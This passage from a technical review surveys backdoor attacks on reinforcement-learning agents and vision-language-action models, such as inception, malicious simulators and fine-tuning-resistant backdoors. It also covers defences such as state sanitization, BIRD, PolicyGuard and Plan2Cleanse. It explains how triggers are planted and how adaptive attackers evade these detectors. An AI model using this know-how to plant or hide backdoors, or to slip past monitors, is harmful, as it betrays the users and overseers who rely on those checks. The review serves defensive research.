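
*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. The attacker first finds the parts of a vision-language-action (VLA) model that change least during fine-tuning, then plants the backdoor by training only those parts. The false demonstrations use objects such as a blue mug in simulated scenes, and the paper reports that the backdoor still produces the attacker's actions after the user fine-tunes the model. The earlier successes of fine-tuning as a defense are therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who had planned for it.

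GoBA is different because the false demonstrations can be in the user's own fine-tuning data, in which case fine-tuning plants the backdoor. The user would then have to train the model again on clean demonstrations to have any chance of removing it. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether that would work.

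## Defences and what they have stopped

A defender can keep the attacker away from training, inspect and repair the trained model, or monitor it while it runs. Each approach requires something the attacker hasn't tampered with, such as the training machine, the simulator or a set of clean observations.

### Before and during training

Rathbun and colleagues (2025) advise developers to isolate their training systems to limit outside access. Isolation would make inception much harder, because Q-Incept has to read and rewrite values in the training machine's memory. It does not protect against code that the victim installs willingly. Daze is delivered in a simulator and TrojanentRL in a software library, and both would work on a machine with no network connection.

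Rathbun and colleagues (2026) recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the user can read, but warn that reading the code is not infallible. A plain version of Daze should be fairly easy to find, because the program has to discard the agent's action and substitute a random one. But legitimate simulators also add random variation (domain randomization). The physical depth camera in the Daze experiments sometimes returned zeros for part of the image when it faced a bright object, so a simulator that blanks out parts of the image could pass for a realistic one. A reviewer would have to notice that the random actions begin when the agent sees a particular kind of image and fails to take a particular action.

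Watching the training run is no easier, because robotics developers may run hundreds or thousands of simulations in parallel, far more than anyone can look at. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a future detector could search for a correlation between the trigger, the target action and the random steps. There should be enough data, since each agent in the MuJoCo tests encountered the trigger about 20,000 times. But the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target action, and a search over all possible pairs will turn up many coincidences.

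A simpler check might work against inception. The victim could keep a log on a separate machine of every action sent to the simulator, then compare it with the training record just before each update. Every relabelled step would appear as a mismatch, unless the attacker could also change the log. Rathbun and colleagues didn't test this. The check would miss Daze, which leaves the agent's chosen action unchanged in the record.

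The table lists the expected effects of these and other precautions, inferred from how the attacks work rather than measured.

| Precaution | Should stop or reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the training machine | An intruder who edits stored experience | Malicious simulators, libraries and downloaded models |
| Reading the simulator's code | A plain version of Daze | Daze disguised as domain randomization |
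| Comparing downloads with the publisher's own release | Altered copies of a library or model | A dishonest publisher |
| Comparing actions sent with actions recorded | Inception | Daze and reward poisoning |
| Checking the range of rewards | TrojDRL and SleeperNets with oversized rewards | Inception and Daze |
| Looking through training pictures and labels | Mislabelled faces and misdrawn lane boundaries | Poison with correct labels |

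The last row also has an exception for mislabelled pictures. In the lane-detector attack that exploits image shrinking, the picture matches its annotation until the software shrinks the picture, so the inspector has to look at the smaller version.

### State sanitization

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed state sanitization, a defence for users who receive an already trained agent and can't guard its training. It cleans each observation before the agent sees it. The defender doesn't need the agent's weights or have to retrain it, but does need a collection of observations that contain no triggers.

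The method works like this:

1. Collect clean observations and treat each one as a long list of numbers.
2. Calculate how these numbers vary together, and find the directions in which the observations vary most. Mathematically, these are the leading eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d of the covariance matrix.
3. Call the space spanned by these directions the safe subspace, E.
4. Replace every new observation s with its projection onto E, which is (u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_du_dᵀ)s, and give the result to the agent.

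Suppose a camera has only two pixels, which are always equally bright in clean pictures, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The safe subspace is then the line on which both pixels are equal. A trigger that brightens the first pixel by 1 and darkens the second by 1 turns (3, 3) into (4, 2). Projection turns this back into (3, 3), so the agent never sees the trigger. But a trigger that brightens both pixels by 1 turns (3, 3) into (4, 4), which is on the line, so projection does not change it.

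The defence guarantees that, given enough clean observations, the sanitized agent will with high probability perform nearly as well as a clean one. This guarantee rests on assumptions that Uddin and colleagues restate for their own version of the method. The trigger must lie entirely outside the safe subspace, triggered observations must not be too large on average, and a small change in the observation must cause only a small change in the backdoored policy's behaviour. The last two matter because the defender estimates the subspace from a sample, so a trace of the trigger may get through.

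The defence depends mainly on the condition on the trigger's position, which an attacker need not satisfy. Some attack papers still adopt this condition. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), for example, assumes that the adversary can insert triggers only outside the safe subspace.

Whether the condition holds depends on the trigger. The true-or-false value used in several of the inception and Daze experiments meets it, because the value is always 0 in clean data. Projection would erase this trigger, and the near-perfect success rates on those tasks would probably fall sharply. Projection would not affect the traffic trigger in Stop-and-Go, which consists of two speeds and a distance. All three vary in ordinary driving, so the safe subspace would be the whole space.

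### Sanitization against inception

Rathbun and colleagues tested sanitization against Q-Incept on Q\*bert, where the undefended attack succeeds every time. The defender must choose a threshold for how many directions to keep. Keeping too few removes details the agent needs to play, while keeping too many lets the trigger through. With the ordinary checkerboard trigger, one threshold cut attack success to 18% while the agent's return stayed high.

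They then repeated the test with a trigger chosen with the defence in mind. At every threshold, either the attack still succeeded or the agent could no longer play.

The attack's designers ran both tests, on one game, and had an interest in the defence failing. But the result is consistent with the theory, which gives no guarantee against triggers inside the safe subspace, and separate evidence shows the same weakness. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) estimated the safe subspace from 32,768 clean samples. With 20,000 dimensions, sanitization neutralised a simple trigger and preserved the agent's performance, but the agent still reacted to a trigger that resembled normal observations. This paper isn't neutral either, because it proposes a rival defence based on detecting unusual activity among the agent's neurons.

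Sanitization did much better in the radio-network study by Uddin and colleagues, where a simplified form of inception had succeeded on 100% of triggered steps. They normally gave the defender 2,048 clean states, but report 100% recovery even with eight. Eight observations can span at most eight directions, so this agent's normal measurements must vary in very few ways. Camera images vary in far more, so a defender with only eight of them would erase most of what the agent needs. Uddin and colleagues also assume that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace, so their study doesn't test the weakness that defeated sanitization on Q\*bert.

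### BIRD

BIRD, which Chen and colleagues published in 2023, tries to repair the agent instead of its observations. The defender searches for a pattern that would sharply reduce the agent's expected return if added to the observations. A pattern that does unusual damage suggests a backdoor and serves as a reconstruction of the trigger. The defender then retrains the agent in a clean environment to remove the neurons that respond to the trigger.

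BIRD therefore needs much more than sanitization does. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, the defender must have the model's parameters and clean data, and must be able to fine-tune the model. The search also uses the agent's value network, which estimates future returns. A supplier may not hand over this network because the agent doesn't need it to choose actions.

Yu and colleagues used BIRD as a baseline for their defence, BehaviorGuard. The table shows average game scores or win rates over 1,000 rounds. QMIX and COMA are algorithms for training teams of agents.

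| Task | Original agent, no trigger | After BIRD, no trigger | After BIRD, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 478 | 404 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 626 | 653 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 1,684 | 1,631 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 31.3% | 29.3% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 44.4% | 42.4% |
| Team task, QMIX | 99.1% | 93.5% | 95.1% |
| Team task, COMA | 95.1% | 91.2% | 93.6% |

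With the trigger present, the repaired agents kept at least 85% of the original performance on every task. The Atari scores vary by 100 points or more between rounds, so small differences there mean little. Yu and colleagues wanted to show that their own method was better, so they had no reason to overstate BIRD's performance. Their results are therefore fairly good evidence that BIRD works on some backdoors, though its poor result against BLAST shows that it misses others.

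How well BIRD works against inception is unknown. Rathbun and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that they have demonstrated the shortcomings of both BIRD and sanitization, and they repeat in their 2026 paper that adversaries can easily evade both. But the 2025 experiments tested only sanitization. The case against BIRD is a general argument that an attacker can respond to any defence aimed at the trigger by choosing a different trigger. That may be right, but BIRD and sanitization work so differently that a failure of one is weak evidence against the other.

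### Scoring each step as it happens

A defender can also look for unusual behaviour without changing the observations or the agent. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) records how an agent behaves in a clean environment, then scores every later step by how unfamiliar it looks. The defender needs no access to the agent's weights or value network.

The score comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction it makes. The uncertainty is low near recorded examples and high far from them. In the simplest case, with one recorded example and an initial uncertainty of 1, the remaining uncertainty about a new step is 1 − k², where k is the similarity between the step and the example. A step with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19, and one with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.99. PolicyGuard compares sequences of observations and actions, which a neural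 network first condenses into shorter lists of numbers.

The model needs a whole episode as input, but a defender who wants to stop a harmful action can't wait for the episode to end. Guo and Huang therefore join the steps so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes, score each combination, and average the middle half of the scores. This worked best with at least 64 endings.

Their paper includes a test against Q-Incept on two Atari games, with a 4×4 square of random pixels as the trigger. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

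| Game | AUROC, TrojDRL | AUROC, Q-Incept | Q-Incept's triggered steps flagged | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.857 | 0.843 | 75.3% | 10.1% |
| Breakout | 0.869 | 0.864 | 79.6% | 9.7% |

The detector does about equally well against both attacks. This makes sense because it examines only the finished agent's behaviour, not whether the attacker produced that behaviour by falsifying rewards or actions.

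False alarms would be a serious problem in use. Guo and Huang tested on an even mixture of steps from normal and backdoored behaviour, but a deployed agent might go for weeks without meeting a trigger. If one step in 1,000 is triggered, the Breakout figures imply about 97 false alarms and 0.8 true ones per 1,000 steps, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. A robot that stopped at every alarm would stop about once every ten steps. Requiring several alarms in a row would help if the trigger stays in view, but the agent might crash before the last of them.

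The detector scores the observation together with the action, so some of its success may come from the strange-looking square. A trigger that looks ordinary might raise the score less. Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knows about PolicyGuard, but they used BackdooRL instead of Q-Incept, in two competitive games. That attacker chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones to receive low scores. At the usual poisoning rate of 20%, the agent didn't learn the backdoor. Above 40% it did, but it also played noticeably worse without the trigger, and its anomaly scores rose well above normal. The result is encouraging for triggers made of an opponent's behaviour, but it doesn't show how well PolicyGuard would detect an inception attack with a less conspicuous trigger.

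Guo and Huang also built backdoors into the agent's program instead of training them into its policy. The program switched from the normal policy to a second, harmful one when the trigger appeared. Detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, while PolicyGuard stayed at 0.868 for image triggers and 0.878 for triggers based on opponents' moves. A customer who can read the program would spot the switch, so this attack matters mainly when the supplier provides the agent as an online service.

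### Searching for the trigger by planning

*Plan2Cleanse* looks for an agent's failures before they happen. The defender takes the opponent's place in a simulator and builds a tree of possible moves, scoring each branch higher the more it harms the agent. The search returns to the most damaging branches and tries moves similar to the best found so far, but sometimes picks a move at random to avoid getting stuck. The defender then replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

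The same planning can protect the agent after deployment. When the opponent makes a move close to one in a known trigger, the program simulates several alternative actions for the agent and picks the one with the best short-term result. The agent otherwise acts as usual, so its normal performance should suffer little.

The paper reports that, in its Humanoid environment, the defence found over 99% of triggers and raised the victim's win rate from 35% to 53%. In a simulated radio network with triggers designed to be hard to find, detection improved by more than 61.4 percentage points. The search can't cover every sequence, so it may miss a rare trigger. It may also find moves that defeat the agent for reasons unrelated to any backdoor, though a defender would want to know about those too.

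*PolicyCleanse*, the earlier method for the same kind of trigger, acknowledges that it is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argues that adapting makes a backdoor weaker and easier to notice, much as Guo and Huang found with theirs.

Some published results have also proved hard to repeat. Plan2Cleanse sought a comparison with SHINE, a 2024 defence that reconstructs triggers and retrains the agent, but couldn't reproduce its reported performance, even with the official code and several email exchanges with SHINE's first author. In Guo and Huang's tests, SHINE reached an AUROC of about 0.8, so other researchers have got it to work at least moderately well.

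### When the simulator belongs to the attacker

All these methods need clean data or a trustworthy place to test the agent. Rathbun and colleagues (2026) argue that Daze removes both, because the victim's only environment is malicious. They tested no defence against Daze and do not describe any existing defence as directly applicable.

| Defence | What the defender needs | What could go wrong in a Daze simulator |
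|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Clean observations | The trigger becomes part of the "safe" data |
| BIRD | The model's weights and a clean environment | Retraining plants the backdoor again |
| PolicyGuard | Thousands of clean episodes | Obeying the trigger looks familiar |
| Plan2Cleanse | A simulator to search | The simulator hides the harm |

For example, Guo and Huang collected 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. In a simulator that shows the trigger on 1% of steps, that many episodes could contain 40,000 triggered steps, and the agent would take the target action on most of them. The detector would learn to treat this behaviour as normal.

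The last row has an exception. In the published version of Daze, the simulator tracks the triggers it inserts itself. If the defender pasted a suspected trigger onto the image after it left the simulator, the simulator would treat the step as ordinary and carry out the harmful action, and the defender would see the reward fall. This wouldn't help with an object the defender placed inside the simulated room, because a malicious simulator could be written to recognise it.

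Rathbun and colleagues call access to clean data infeasible, which seems too strong for a robot that will work in the real world. The robot's own camera can record observations that never passed through the simulator, and sanitization needs only these. Recording 32,768 of them at ten a second would take about 55 minutes, though successive images are so alike that the defender might need several hours of varied driving. PolicyGuard would need four million steps of normal behaviour, which would take about 111 hours at the same rate. That is demanding but not impossible. The defender could also test the agent in a simulator from a different developer. In both cases, differences between the training simulator and the new environment could cause false alarms.

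### Why real objects defeat methods built for small patches

Backdoor defences for classifiers are older than those for agents, but most were designed for digital patches. Wenger and colleagues tested four leading defences on networks backdoored with worn objects as triggers and found them ineffective, because real objects violate the defences' assumptions.

For each label, Neural Cleanse, a widely used defence from 2019, searches for the smallest change that would make the network give that label to any picture. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, the method treats this as a sign of a backdoor and the change as a reconstruction of the trigger. This suits a trigger such as a yellow square in a fixed corner. But a pair of sunglasses covers much of the face, moves with the head, and looks different on each person, so no single small pattern at a fixed position reproduces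 it, and the label the attacker chose may not stand out.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which failed on the traffic triggers and on BLAST, work only if the network responds differently to triggered and clean pictures. A digital patch is unlike anything in the clean data, so the network may respond to it distinctively. Sunglasses affect the same features the network uses to recognise people, so the response is harder to separate from the normal variation between faces.

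These backdoors tend to misfire on accessories similar to the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to guess the exact object, an advantage that digital patches don't offer. A company could photograph a few employees in common accessories and check whether the system starts to mistake them all for the same person. This requires no access to the network's weights or training data. It would work less well on a more selective backdoor, such as the sunglasses backdoor in networks also trained on people in eyeglasses, because the defender might have to try many pairs before finding one that set it off.
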